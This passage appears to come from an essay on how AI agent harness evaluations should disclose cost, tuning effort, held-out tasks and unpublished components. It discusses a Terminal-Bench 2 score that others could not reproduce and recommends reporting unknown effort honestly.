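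The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, run by the Princeton group behind *AI Agents That Matter*, publishes the cost of each evaluation next to its accuracy, along with records of the runs. Readers can therefore see when an agent gets its accuracy from many extra model calls, but not how much its developer tuned it beforehand. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) offers a standard way to record what Zhang and colleagues ask for, as well as changes the harness makes during a run. Recording those changes matters for agents that rewrite their own tools, because a description of the starting harness no longer fits the one that finished the task.

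### Cost, secrecy and effort that nobody counted

Some of this disclosure takes almost no extra work, because the software that runs the development tests can also count versions, model calls and spending. If a search scores 60 versions once each, running the winner three more times adds only 5% to the number of runs. Holding out tasks is a bigger sacrifice when a benchmark has only 89, as Lee and colleagues object. A developer who can't spare any can at least test the finished harness on another benchmark. If neither is possible, the paper should call its result the best score found on those tasks, without claiming that the harness is better in general.

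Companies may refuse to publish prompts and code that give them a commercial advantage. They could still report how many versions they tried, which tasks they saw and how they chose the final version, since these details reveal little about the design. Without the code, outsiders may be unable to confirm a score. ForgeCode leads the Opus 4.6 results in *Meta-Harness* with 81.8% on Terminal-Bench 2, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that figure from the public code and suspect that it depends on unpublished components. An independent evaluator could resolve such cases by inspecting the harness in confidence.

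Some effort cannot be counted, such as the hours of experience that went into the instructions in Codex, or the amount of a model's training that took place in its native harness. Knowledge also spreads between projects. The original *Agentic Harness Engineering* search began by collecting ideas from public coding agents, and Wang and colleagues switched that step off so that other people's tuning would not count as a result of the search. For a production harness, an honest entry under "Working time" will often be "unknown". A made-up estimate would be worse, and omitting the row would suggest that the effort was equal.

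Unknown optimisation effort limits some conclusions more than others. A buyer comparing two finished harnesses can rely on a test with new tasks, however long each harness took to build. A researcher who claims that a particular design feature made a harness better than the baseline needs to know what else the developers did, or has to add only that feature to the baseline and measure the difference.
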